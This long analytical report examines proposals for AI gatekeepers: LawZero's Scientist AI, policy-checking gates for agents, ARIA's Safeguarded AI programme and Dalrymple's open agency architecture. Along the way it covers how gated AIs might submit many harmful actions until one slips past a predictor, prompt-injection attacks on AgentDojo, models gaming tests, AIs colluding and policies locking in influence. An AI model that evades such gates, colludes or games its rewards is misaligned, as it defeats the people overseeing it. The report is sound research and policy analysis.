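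Bengio and colleagues planned to start by adapting existing language models, which they concede are not perfectly reliable, and later train a Scientist AI from scratch. They require the guard to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. This is demanding because an estimating gate would have to keep up with every new generation of models, whereas a proof checker can be a small program however capable the AI is. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, critics say Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter because frontier models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match.

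Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to build the system. Its main publication on safety so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is a mathematical argument. The paper describes a gate that compares the odds of harm if it releases an output with the odds if it withholds it, and blocks the output if releasing it would multiply the odds by too much. An action that raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent multiplies the odds by about ten. One that raises it from 30 to 31 per cent multiplies them by only 1.05, although it adds slightly more risk. A gate that allowed the odds to double would therefore block the first action and approve the second. Dalrymple's limit of one in ten thousand on added harm would block both.

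Most of the argument concerns whether training could accidentally produce a dangerous predictor. The central theorem is:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any one level of training error, before training makes any of them more likely. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

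The argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which a predictor is unlikely to produce by chance. They expect *C* to be modest because training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause in the world. Nobody has yet measured either quantity for a real system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and announces experiments to test them.

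The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or questions designed to fool the predictor. Honest mistakes matter a lot for a gatekeeper because the AI being checked chooses which actions to submit. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an AI that submits 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The operator could reduce this risk by suspending the AI after a few refusals.

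LawZero plans to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. In September 2026, Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the money will help pay for researchers and computing infrastructure. The case for the guardrail is still mostly theoretical. In November 2026, LawZero's research page featured the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. None of them tests the guardrail on an AI agent.

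### Checking agents against written policies

Other researchers have built narrower gates that check a language-model agent's actions against a company's written policies. These gates address a basic weakness that *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes in simulated customer-service tests, where some software tools accept any well-formed request. If the agent asks to cancel a non-refundable reservation, the tool cancels it, even though the policy forbids this.

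*Soteria* (2026) presents a gate that checks an agent's whole plan before the first step. It uses Dafny, a program that proves properties of software, to establish that every request meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every possible run obeys the policy. The proof relies on a contract for each tool, which states what the tool needs and what it will return. These contracts serve as a world model. If a booking system returns something its contract excludes, the proof no longer applies.

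In *NOMOS* (2026), a language model translates written policies into rules, and ordinary software enforces them. The translation can go wrong, and software that perfectly enforces a faulty rule can still let an attack through, so another program first inspects the rules for structural faults. The researchers tried the system on parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. When they left out one of the inspections, attacks succeeded in 14.3, 2.1 and 7.3 per cent of the test pairs in three suites.

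The share of harmless actions such a gate refuses depends heavily on the job. The gate in *NOMOS* lets an agent act only on targets the user has named. It refuses few harmless payments, because the user usually names the recipient. *NOMOS* calls the rule "prohibitively expensive" for open-ended messaging, where an agent often has to find the right person by reading other messages.

A language model can judge such cases more flexibly, but its mistakes are harder to predict. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses one as the verifier. In one test, the verifier accepted an agent's claim that a gift card had $200 on it and would cover a $192 fare difference. The card didn't have enough money on it, and the booking system caught the error. In another test, the verifier rejected the reply "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because it applied the requirement for a "yes" too literally. These two cases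 don't show how often the verifier makes either mistake.

### A number for every question

A low estimate can also give false reassurance. In a test from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an agent was handling an appeal to restore a video when a forecasting tool gave its next step a risk score of zero. The agent concluded that it had met all the procedural conditions and went ahead, although the score meant only that the tool had not predicted a problem. With a proof, the operator can at least look up which conditions the verifier checked.

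A small program can confirm that a proof certificate is valid, but not that a predictor's estimate of 1 per cent is correct. People have to trust the predictor itself, which is why LawZero puts so much effort into arguing that it would be honest. Using estimated risk therefore brings back part of the problem that gatekeepers were meant to avoid.

In exchange, a general risk predictor can assess almost anything people can describe in words. A proof-based gate for the power grid can't assess a hospital's staffing plan until someone builds a model of the hospital, which slows the gate's spread. The predictor would give a risk estimate for the plan immediately, even if it had learned little about hospitals. It could withhold estimates that were too uncertain, but its designers would have to choose that limit. Extending its authority to another industry might take little more than permission to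 use it for different questions.

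## How far did ARIA mean gatekeeping to spread, and what became of the plan?

Dalrymple planned for proof-based gates to spread widely, even though each new industry would need its own model. The plan in his 2024 thesis for ARIA would start with a gate on one piece of infrastructure and end with an international agreement on how to use frontier AI.

### From one demonstration to an agreement

Dalrymple wanted to show, in at least one narrow domain, that AI with quantitative guarantees could outperform existing operations and cope better when things went wrong. He wanted a domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Besides the electricity grid, he suggested supply chains, clinical trials and the way mobile networks share out radio channels.

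Dalrymple hoped this would lead scientists worldwide to agree that people could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs. They would also have to agree that this would take less than 15 years and that gated AI would meanwhile yield more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI. He used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that, if they agreed, rivals in the race to build powerful AI would have a reason to take the gated path together.

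Dalrymple meant the arrangement to be temporary, lasting only until it ended the **acute risk period**, the time during which someone could cause a global catastrophe with unsafe AI. Until then, everyone who joined the agreement would use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems, some of which would help build defences. Once the defences were good enough, people could safely release superhuman agents without the restriction. He did not say who would decide when that point had come, even though the restriction might last more than a decade before then.

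His candidate uses for his "viable, universal solution" included medical devices, aircraft, research planning and "complex business processes". Much of what a large firm does could count as a complex business process, so gates for that work would reach far beyond infrastructure.

His rules on ownership followed from the same ambition. Researchers working on the shared languages and software had to publish their results openly, and could take out patents only if they pledged not to use them aggressively. Patents held by many different owners would have hindered the "global assurance mechanism" he wanted to build on this platform. He noted that even parties who distrust each other might check one another's certificates with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One government could then confirm that another's AI meets a norm without seeing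 how the AI works.

Under this mechanism, each party would run its own AI and check everyone else's, much as states verify each other's compliance with an arms treaty. There would be no central gatekeeper, but the norm would leave very little powerful AI outside a gate. Looking back in the 2026 edition, Ammann described the original aim more bluntly than Dalrymple had, as building consensus that powerful AI "should only deploy through verifiable 'gatekeeper' frameworks". On her account, the programme was working towards a universal requirement that rivals would adopt by agreement. ARIA could only fund research that might persuade them to adopt it.

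In a revision of the first thesis, Dalrymple proposed modest steps towards an agreement: joint workshops, research visits, online working groups and arrangements for sharing safety information with similar organisations abroad. These might have made scientists in different countries more likely to agree, but none would have bound a government or a company.

### Three areas and £59 million

ARIA launched the programme in April 2024 with £59 million to spend over four years. This was about 7 per cent of the agency's five-year budget of £800 million, as reported in TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024).

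Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection. Some people doubt that real-world safety can be formally specified, so the scaffolding area would develop a language for models and specifications, and software that experts could use without being mathematicians. Others doubt that an AI with proven limits on its risk could compete economically, so the machine-learning area would train one, at least in simulation, and show that it outperformed uncertified systems. The third objection is that organisations would buy mainstream AI instead. The applications area would get at least one organisation to rely on a gated system in its daily work.

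ARIA's announcements and a notice to software developers in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* show how the agency planned to divide much of the money. The last row is a later addition.

| Part of the programme | Money offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of models, specifications and proofs | £3.5m in the first call | 22 projects, 15 of them still active |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2m | Went ahead, with a wider scope |
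| Machine learning | £18m for one organisation | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m | Nine teams |
| Applications, second phase | £8.4m | Dropped before the call opened |
| Cybersecurity applications | £20m | Eight projects, worth £22m |

The theory projects are highly mathematical. ARIA wants them to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write models, specifications and certificates. One project, at the University of Birmingham, works on supermartingale certificates, the kind that the toy transformer used.

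The machine-learning area would have created the most powerful institution in the plan. Dalrymple wanted a single British organisation to do the machine-learning work under strict security, because a method for making AI provably follow a specification would also work for a harmful one. A diverse board would decide what to publish and which products to release, with the sole mission of ensuring that the benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks. This was the closest the thesis came to specifying who would control the technology behind the gatekeepers.

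### What the application teams delivered

In its first call for applications, ARIA (2024) looked for product developers and for organisations that might use their products, in safety-critical fields where AI was too unreliable to deploy at scale. It planned to fund ten teams with £5.4 million, about £540,000 per team on average. By April 2025, ARIA had funded nine teams, and the University of Oxford led two of them.

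According to the thesis, these teams would work part-time, finding out what users needed and drafting models and specifications by hand before the programme's software was ready. ARIA did not ask them to install a gate. Two to four full teams would later use the software to build working systems.

The pharmaceutical supply chain team led by HASH did roughly what ARIA had asked. Besides its interviews and its library of models, the team identified the most promising uses of gated AI in the industry and checked them with people who work in it. ARIA reports that the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI products. ARIA's programme page has no results from the other eight teams and no report of any team putting a gate in control of a live system.

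ARIA let all nine projects run to their planned end and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. But it dropped the second phase, in which full teams would have tried to build a gated system. The first step of Dalrymple's plan therefore remains untested. The programme did not show whether a gate would improve a power grid, or whether such an improvement would impress scientists and governments.

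### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, ARIA was about to choose the organisation to receive the £18 million for machine learning. Dalrymple told colleagues he would probably turn down every applicant. He recalled in an interview with ARIA that the agency's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

The organisation would mainly have adapted frontier models for jobs such as building world models and finding proofs. Dalrymple had come to expect many of these abilities to arrive soon by default, as developers improved their general-purpose models. Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. The non-profit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had found the same in its tests.

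Dalrymple's argument is more convincing for finding proofs than for training controllers. Developers already have good reasons to make models better at mathematics and programming, which should also make them better at finding proofs. But the machine-learning area was also supposed to train controllers in a form that is easy to verify, and it's less clear why a company that sells general-purpose AI would do that unless its customers or a regulator demanded certificates. Dalrymple said only that he expected "many" of the abilities to arrive.

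Dalrymple moved the emphasis to the software toolkit, which he now wanted to cover computer hardware, ordinary software and groups of AI agents as well as physical plants. ARIA would release it as open source so that AI companies could train their models on it. Companies often train a model to write code by rewarding it for passing tests, and the model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. A proof checker is much harder to fool because the code has to be correct in every case. The toolkit's intended users now include the companies that Dalrymple once hoped would accept a gate.

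In early 2026, ARIA gave a different reason for dropping the second phase of applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that carried much less risk than a general-purpose chat service, partly because it thought developers might decide not to make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false.

A gate controls only the AI that has to pass through it. A grid operator can put one between its own AI and its power stations, and that gate will work whatever AI other people use. But it does nothing to restrain an attacker who can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Confining rogue AI behind gates could protect the world only if nearly everyone had to use them.

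After almost three years as director, Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, who had helped him run it from the start, and he became its technical adviser. ARIA limits directors' terms so that they will cut projects that aren't working and concentrate on promising ones (ARIA, 2026), which means the handover alone doesn't show that his plan had failed. ARIA's programme page still named Ammann as director in October 2026. The November version keeps the announcement of her appointment but lists no director and gives no reason.

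### Protecting the targets instead

Ammann published the new thesis in May 2026. She wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that the programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

She gave no evidence for this judgement. In the interview she cites for the change, Dalrymple talks about the speed of AI progress but not about international agreement. Faster progress could make agreement in time less likely, even if governments were as willing as before, because it leaves less time to complete a demonstration, persuade scientists and negotiate.

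The 2024 plan already included resilience, with gated AI helping society withstand rogue AIs. But Dalrymple also needed rivals to accept limits on their own AI during that work. Ammann's approach doesn't depend on their consent. If engineers prove that the software protecting a waterworks is free of a certain kind of exploitable flaw, an attacker can't get in that way, whether or not the attacker's government has agreed to limit its AI.

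The programme started with cybersecurity, where AI was making attacks easier and engineers had already shown that formal verification could work. Kathleen Fisher, who had led the HACMS project at DARPA, had also become ARIA's chief executive. ARIA (2026) argued in its call for proposals that proofs can eliminate whole classes of attack, which would let defenders focus their limited resources elsewhere. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter from the agency, compared the effort it had in mind to the work that prevented computer failures in the year 2000.

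ARIA offered most of the money to "Blue Teams", which build important software components and prove that they are secure. The first call, which closed on 1 July 2026, offered each team between £2.5 million and £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. The teams work in eight-week sprints so they can change their goals as AI improves. A separate red team attacks each verified system, because a proof covers only the threats that the Blue Team has written down.

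The eight projects ARIA chose range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has not yet published results from them on its programme page. Before the call, Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall for links between parts of critical infrastructure. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for these links but now often send the same messages over the internet.

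A firewall is a kind of gate because it blocks messages that break its rules. But even a flawless firewall, like the permission checks already on sale, could let through an authorised order that blacks out a county. The programme has started with tasks that are easier to specify and put off the part of gatekeeping that requires a model of the physical world.

Ammann does want to return to that part. Her thesis lists energy dispatch, water treatment and drug supply chains among possible later uses. It is uncertain whether ARIA will pay for them. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann was still asking whether progress would justify another call for applications that year. In December 2026, ARIA was accepting cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis but had not set dates for the next round of reviews. It expected to fund only a few more projects.

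### Tools without a gatekeeper

ARIA now expects other people to decide what its tools are for. Ammann thinks the most important applications will come after the programme ends, from researchers, companies and others who build on the toolkit. This makes the programme depend less on a single demonstration, but it also means nobody at ARIA is planning who would run a gate or what it would be allowed to block.

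When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, it also gave up the organisation whose board would have controlled releases. The work on public deliberation survived because Dalrymple had already moved it to the scaffolding area. ARIA is funding six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study how specifications and verification can reflect society's values and remain open to effective governance. The teams can propose institutions, but ARIA has no power to set up a regulator or make companies obey one.

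Ammann treats control as an unsettled question. She asks how institutions that use verified systems can stay accountable, and how people affected by them can contest their decisions. She also points out that a proof is useful only if other parties are willing to act on it. For example, a regulator that accepts a company's certificate needs good reason to believe the certificate describes the system the company is actually running.

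A grid operator could just as well use the same tools to check only its own dispatcher. Because ARIA chose to make the toolkit open source, it would have little say over which of these uses came about.

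## Would an open agency leave power with many parties?

Before he joined ARIA, Dalrymple had a much fuller answer about who would control a gatekeeper. He proposed an **open agency**, in which modelling, planning, choosing, acting and auditing are separate roles answerable to people, rather than the work of one AI agent. Governments, companies and other groups would bargain over what a very powerful AI should do. But the design also has a single AI policy acting on a planetary scale, so power could easily become concentrated despite the intention to share it.

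### Separate roles

The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he proposes organising advanced AI more like an institution, and argues against picturing it as one agent that makes its own plans and carries them out.

Suppose a government wants a vaccine factory. People ask several AI models for plans. Other models compare the plans and look for faults, which helps people choose one. Specialised systems then build the factory in small steps, with fixed budgets and deadlines, while separate monitors check the results. Because one system plans and another acts, the plan has to be written in a form the second system can follow, which also lets people read it. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

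The roles in an open agency could all belong to one owner. Drexler notes that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them, so one company could supply the planners, the critics and the monitors. The government would still choose the plan, but it would depend on that company for every option and every warning.

One reader of the essay doubted that an agency could act fast enough to stop a hostile AI if people had to make the decisions. Another replied that AI models could judge the plans against people's preferences, which would let the whole process run in real time. This would make the agency faster by removing human decisions, which were the main thing keeping the company's models from running the project themselves.

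### From scientific papers to a policy for the planet

Dalrymple published his version in December 2022 under his online name, davidad, as *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It works roughly as follows:

1. **Modellers** are AI services that turn scientific knowledge into a formal world model. People review their changes, and some modellers search for events that the model allows but scientists would find very surprising.
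2. **Elicitors** help people express what they want in the language of the model. Some of them look for futures that satisfy every recorded wish but that people would hate.
3. **Policy search** trains AI policies inside the world model. A policy is a rule that chooses an action for each situation, and the search tries many ways of weighting people's wishes against each other.
4. **Verified simulation** looks for ways each policy could go wrong and proves limits on the damage. Other AIs can speed up this search but can't change its answer.
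5. A **bargaining solver** calculates how much each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects a compromise.
6. In the **stakeholder review**, people read reports on the chosen policy and on what would happen without it, then decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by weighted majority vote.
7. The **top-level policy** makes broad decisions and delegates the detailed work.
8. **Task policies** do narrow jobs, such as controlling a robot, and stop after a short time.

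The early steps closely resemble the workflow Dalrymple later designed for ARIA, but the later steps go well beyond a gatekeeper because the stakeholders approve a single policy that then initiates actions itself.

It is unclear how long that policy would run before people had to renew it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, gives a week as an example time limit for the top-level policy and a minute for a task policy. Dalrymple's own post suggests that the founding coalition might set the top-level limit at "some number of decades". Stakeholders would have far more control if they could withdraw their consent every week than if they had to wait decades.

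### What the bargain would give each side

Dalrymple also helped to write a plan for a prototype, *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture*, in which Turan, Collins and colleagues (2023) propose a method called Nash bargaining. Each stakeholder has a fallback, the result it can expect if the talks fail. For two stakeholders, the solver chooses the option that maximises

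(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u* is the value of the option to a stakeholder and *d* is the value of its fallback. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the formula favours compromises.

For the fallback, Turan and colleagues use a "random dictator", in which a draw picks one stakeholder, who gets its favourite option. Suppose two countries are planning laboratories to detect engineered viruses. Each values having all the laboratories at 1, having none at 0 and an even division at 0.75. If each has an equal chance of winning the draw, the fallback is worth 0.5 to each. The even division gives each country 0.25 more than the fallback, and no other plan or lottery between plans gives a higher product of the two countries' gains.

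If the first country would instead win the draw three times out of four, its fallback rises to 0.75, so the even division gives it no gain. The best option becomes a lottery with a one-in-three chance that the first country gets everything and a two-in-three chance of an even division. The first country can expect 0.83 and the second only 0.5, a third less than before.

The formula treats both countries alike in both cases. The second country does worse because somebody gave its rival better odds in the draw. Dalrymple would take the random numbers for such lotteries from a public source that anyone can verify, which would stop people from rigging the draw but wouldn't settle what the odds should be. The stakeholder review has the same problem, since in a weighted vote a country with three-quarters of the votes could approve a policy alone.

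### Four hypotheses

Dalrymple's plan depends on four hypotheses, and each could turn out to be false:

| Hypothesis | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific sufficiency | People can fully understand a world model that is accurate enough to end the acute risk period | Every model that people understand omits something important, or real events keep falling outside its predictions |
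| Deontic sufficiency | A short enough list of forbidden outcomes can rule out existential catastrophe, and a policy can comply with it | People find a catastrophe that the list permits, or no useful policy can comply |
| Model-checking feasibility | Software can prove useful limits on what a trained policy will do, soon enough for powerful parties to switch to this approach | Proofs work only for weak policies, or they arrive after rivals have deployed unchecked AI |
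| Time-bounded optimisation | A highly capable AI can work to a deadline without locking in its influence | Capable policies keep finding ways to control events after the deadline |

Kolly and Segerie explain that the model could leave out physics more fundamental than quantum chemistry, because a policy that passed the check would be too cautious to interfere with a particle accelerator, and nobody would need to predict what would happen if it did. Dalrymple thought the model would cost less to build than the Large Hadron Collider, but a later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's essay found that estimate very implausible.

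Dalrymple defends deontic sufficiency with the analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. He hoped to write most of the list in terms of boundaries, such as the boundary between a person's body and everything outside it. Violence and pandemics cross that boundary, so the AI would have to prevent them. Cancer develops inside the boundary, so the AI probably couldn't be used to cure it.

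Evidence for model checking was improving in 2023. According to Kolly and Segerie, researchers could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. But checks on AI policies that act over time still worked only in simple environments.

Dalrymple was most confident about time limits. A trainer can make the AI's reward turn negative after a deadline unless the AI has shut down gracefully. This gives the AI a reason to stop on time, but it doesn't let people stop the AI early or, by itself, prevent the AI from making permanent changes before the deadline.

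He expected that any false hypothesis would be discovered before deployment, producing "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is convincing for model checking, since nothing would be deployed without a proof. It is less convincing for deontic sufficiency, because neither the proof nor the review would catch a catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

### Ending the acute risk period

In *AI Neorealism* (2022), Dalrymple asks how to build an AI system that could ethically end the acute risk period without creating catastrophic risks worse than those people already face. He calls this question, together with a test for judging answers to it, the Neorealist Success Model. The open agency architecture was his answer at the time. He didn't think the AI had to share all human values, and he thought trying to build one that did would probably take too long.

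He considers a strategy good if it would be better than the default for every member of a coalition large enough to carry it out, judged by what those members would want if they were well informed. The coalition would need to be roughly a weighted majority of the people whose decisions about AI matter strategically. Two governments and three companies might be enough if they controlled most advanced AI. People outside the coalition would depend on its members to care about them.

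A plan could therefore pass this test without producing a **stable multipolar outcome**, in which several powers persist and none can overturn the arrangement. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* explains why stability would be hard to achieve. As new technology spreads, one country might become able to disable every rival's military, including its nuclear weapons, with little retaliation. It would probably use that advantage to secure its influence permanently before anyone else caught up. The essay argues that the leading AI project is more likely to attempt sole control than shared power. But it also rates sole control as more likely to end in catastrophe, through misuse or neglected safety, so it considers success under sole control about as likely as success under shared power.

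Shared power has its own dangers. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that people could keep some influence among several superintelligent AIs by joining coalitions, as small states do now. But long, wasteful wars between the AIs could kill people even if many of the AIs were on their side.

### Many stakeholders, one policy

Some parts of Dalrymple's architecture would spread authority among many parties. The bargaining solver is designed to leave every stakeholder better off than they would be under their fallback. The review lets stakeholders reject the result, and time limits require them to renew their consent. Keeping the parts separate also makes it harder for the AIs to conspire. Dalrymple accepts Drexler's argument that large, diverse groups of AIs can be kept from colluding, though he expects that two very capable AIs set to debate each other would eventually collude.

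Other parts concentrate authority. All the stakeholders depend on one world model. Its version-control system would record where they disagree, but the proof needs a definite set of models to check against. If that set leaves out a danger that only one small country worries about, the proof won't cover it either. Dalrymple's credal sets would help if the modellers included that country's view, but a large enough group could still exclude it.

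The top-level policy is a bigger problem. A footnote in Dalrymple's post describes an initial period in which the agent builds "planetary-scale infrastructure" and the safety check counts only harms caused by the agent's own actions. The footnote presents this as an exception, which implies that the agent would afterwards have to keep the forbidden outcomes, such as pandemics and wars, rare whoever caused them. That would make it a guardian as well as a gatekeeper, and it would presumably need enough surveillance and physical power to stop a government that resisted.

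Renewing consent might not be enough to check such a system. Suppose the two countries begin with equal fallbacks and agree to share control equally. Over the next 20 years, the AI builds most of its infrastructure in the first country because land and energy are cheaper there. When the time limit expires, that country can threaten to keep the infrastructure for itself. If this gives it the stronger fallback in the earlier example, the Nash bargaining solution would now give it 0.83 and its partner 0.5. The partner would have done better to demand protection in the original agreement, such as the ability to disable equipment in the first country.

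The list of forbidden outcomes could also miss a gradual loss of power. One danger described in *AI Neorealism* is that AI acquires nearly all the means of production through transactions that each look innocent, without anyone's body or home being invaded. Dalrymple wanted the specification to guarantee everyone enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living, which would prevent mass poverty. But people could keep their incomes and still lose all influence over the economy.

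The architecture therefore doesn't produce a stable multipolar outcome by itself. Many parties would decide what the top-level policy does, but that policy would hold most of the power to act. The parties would remain independent powers only if each could still resist the policy, or a partner who captured it, and Dalrymple's post doesn't say how they would do so. The post does describe the system as a temporary measure to buy time. Dalrymple hoped people would later develop AI they could trust more deeply, and agreed that humanity shouldn't defer to this system forever.

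### Cost, timing and who gets a seat

Kolly and Segerie liked the plan but called it "crazy". They thought the major AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. Turan and colleagues accept that the plan could slow AI development, and consider this a benefit if every major company takes part, because it gives people more time to work on safety. Companies that refuse could take a faster and riskier path. Dalrymple replies that rivals would be more willing to join if they knew how the resulting AI would be governed and believed that even the winner of a race might face catastrophe.

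Timing was a related worry. The plan needs AI that can help formalise much of science. Kolly and Segerie thought this would take more ability than writing papers for a leading machine-learning conference, and that AI able to write such papers could already start improving itself. The builders would then have to keep everyone from starting that process while they finished the model. Dalrymple's timetable called for commitments from AI companies by 2028 at the latest and an international consortium by 2029. He compared the consortium's structure to the International Space Station, with different countries and companies contributing different parts. Segerie later reviewed the plan's progress and concluded that it probably wouldn't happen in time. He also thought international coordination was an even bigger obstacle than he had first believed.

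Kolly and Segerie's most important question for the distribution of power is who would count as a stakeholder. They list countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies and future generations, and ask how to weigh these groups and who would represent them. Dalrymple concedes that anyone who imposes the architecture must also say who gets high bargaining power, and suggests citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. That is a reasonable start, but a citizens' assembly and a government would have very different fallbacks if bargaining failed, and an AI company with its own data centres might have a stronger one than either.

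Turan and colleagues proposed testing the bargaining on smaller decisions first, such as dividing a public budget. A city could try this without an AI that models the world. The trial would show whether people accept the results, though residents who dislike them can still vote out the council.

### How much the worst case has to do

Nate Soares, who headed the AI safety non-profit MIRI, raised a technical doubt in a comment on Dalrymple's post. The credal set has to be wide enough that, for any harmful scheme, at least one of its models predicts the harm. Otherwise, a policy could include a scheme whose harm none of the models predicts and still pass the proof. But the set also has to be narrow enough for useful policies to pass, and no policy will pass if the set includes every physically possible accident, however improbable.

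Soares thought that much of the work in the plan is finding a set that does both. If such sets exist, he argued, there should be a toy example in which only mild and harmless policies satisfy the theorem. By Soares's account, Dalrymple agreed this should be possible and said it was on his list of things to demonstrate.

Kolly and Segerie had suggested a similar test, in which researchers would apply credal sets to a game like Super Mario and then to a power grid. Segerie reported in a later review that nobody had published such a test after two years. The lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers. Another reader, who had studied the mathematics for half a year, couldn't work out what the proposed game was. A later comment said that ARIA had asked for a video-game demonstration in a funding call, which suggests the agency took the objection seriously.

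If no credal set is both wide enough and narrow enough, people will have to decide which remote possibilities to ignore. Those decisions will affect power as well as safety, because they will favour some stakeholders over others.

### Building it from the bottom up

The Gaia Network aims to reach the same goals without one enormous project. In *Gaia Network*, Leventov and Kaufmann (2023) imagine something like the World Wide Web, with models in place of pages. A farmer might run a model of one field and connect it to soil sensors. That model could use other models of the weather or crop diseases, and a neighbouring farm could use its results.

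Several models of the same field can compete, and users choose the one that predicts best, so nobody has to accept a single official model. The network scores models by free energy, a measure of how poorly a model explains its data, with a penalty for unnecessary complexity. This score is also a basis for paying people who improve the models. Leventov and Kaufmann expect false models to lose influence as new observations contradict them. The network also keeps its history so that users can undo mistakes.

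Each model also stays close to the decisions it informs, so on the farm a bad prediction shows up at the next harvest. In Dalrymple's architecture, a long process separates the modellers from the AI that acts. Leventov and Kaufmann think many small loops like the farm's would be harder to deceive than one loop for the whole of civilisation. They also ask whether Dalrymple's plan leaves room for ordinary companies or "implies a planned economy all the way down". Under their own plan, existing regulators could keep working, for instance by telling a bank to change how it models risk.

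But a decentralised network can still reach everywhere. Leventov and Kaufmann expect it to spread from farms to factories and energy systems, and eventually to "close over" the economy. They think this would improve safety, because a hostile AI would find it harder to gather resources secretly if much of the economy used the network. An illustrated primer on the network (2024) also describes it as a gatekeeper that would evaluate actions against people's preferences. A company outside it might then struggle to find customers or insurance, even if membership weren't formally compulsory.

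The project was still at an early stage. The start-up Digital Gaia had built a prototype for land use and agriculture in 2023. According to the primer, the mechanisms to prevent collusion don't exist yet, and questions of law, ownership and governance remain open. The people who write the network's protocol or decide which models regulators accept could gain considerable power, though owners of competing models could try to leave for another network.

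### Defence instead of a common policy

Drexler has since moved further from the idea of a single system that keeps everyone safe. In January 2025, he argued in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that people can use AI to make AI safe without trusting it. His later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, adds an argument about why powerful states might prefer to share power.

Drexler argues that AI could make the world so much richer that fighting for a larger share would no longer be worth the risk. Suppose two states each have half the world's resources, and AI could multiply the total by a thousand if they cooperate. One state could gamble on getting 90 per cent of the larger total, but if it failed, it would have only its present resources. If it values wealth logarithmically, so that each doubling is worth the same, it should gamble only if the chance of failure is below about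 8 per cent. If AI would only double the total, it should accept a chance of up to 46 per cent. Drexler also argues that no state can be confident of winning a race, because it can't know what its rivals have secretly developed.

The calculation fails for leaders who want dominance for its own sake. Fear can also drive a state to attack even if it doesn't want more wealth. Drexler recognises that abundance doesn't provide security, so he proposes that states use AI to build defences quickly and to verify each other's weapons without revealing other secrets. If defence becomes much easier than attack, several powers could persist without a common AI policy governing them all.

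That condition may not hold. In a discussion of *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, one participant worries that nobody may be able to do much if technology favours attackers. A reply paraphrases Drexler's answer that better verification could help states tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one, which they have usually found hard. Even then, one company might come to own most of the AI that builds the defences. A forum summary of *How and Why to Read Drexler on AI* says he leaves the future concentration of economic power underexplored.

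Dalrymple stopped using "Open Agency Architecture" as the name of a specific plan in March 2024, though he still considered Safeguarded AI an open agency. ARIA has kept a more modest form of the bargaining. Ammann wants researchers to find ways for stakeholders to agree on acceptable risks and safety specifications, even when information about their preferences is incomplete. Stakeholders could strike a separate bargain for each power grid or supply chain, without a top-level policy for the planet. However, a company that stayed out of those bargains could continue as before.

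## Does the difficulty of formal modelling keep a gatekeeper's remit small?

A separate bargain for each power grid or supply chain would leave most of the economy without a gatekeeper. The difficulty of formal modelling is another reason to expect gatekeepers' remits to stay small. A gatekeeper that relies on proof can judge an action only if someone has modelled its consequences mathematically. Engineers can do that for power lines, computer chips and delivery routes, but nobody can do it for an election campaign, a sales pitch or a research project whose results are still unknown. If gatekeepers can cover only what can be modelled, none could govern the whole economy.

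Most of the debate has been about how much of the world people can model, but the argument also depends on what a gatekeeper does with an action it can't model.

### Where ARIA wanted to start

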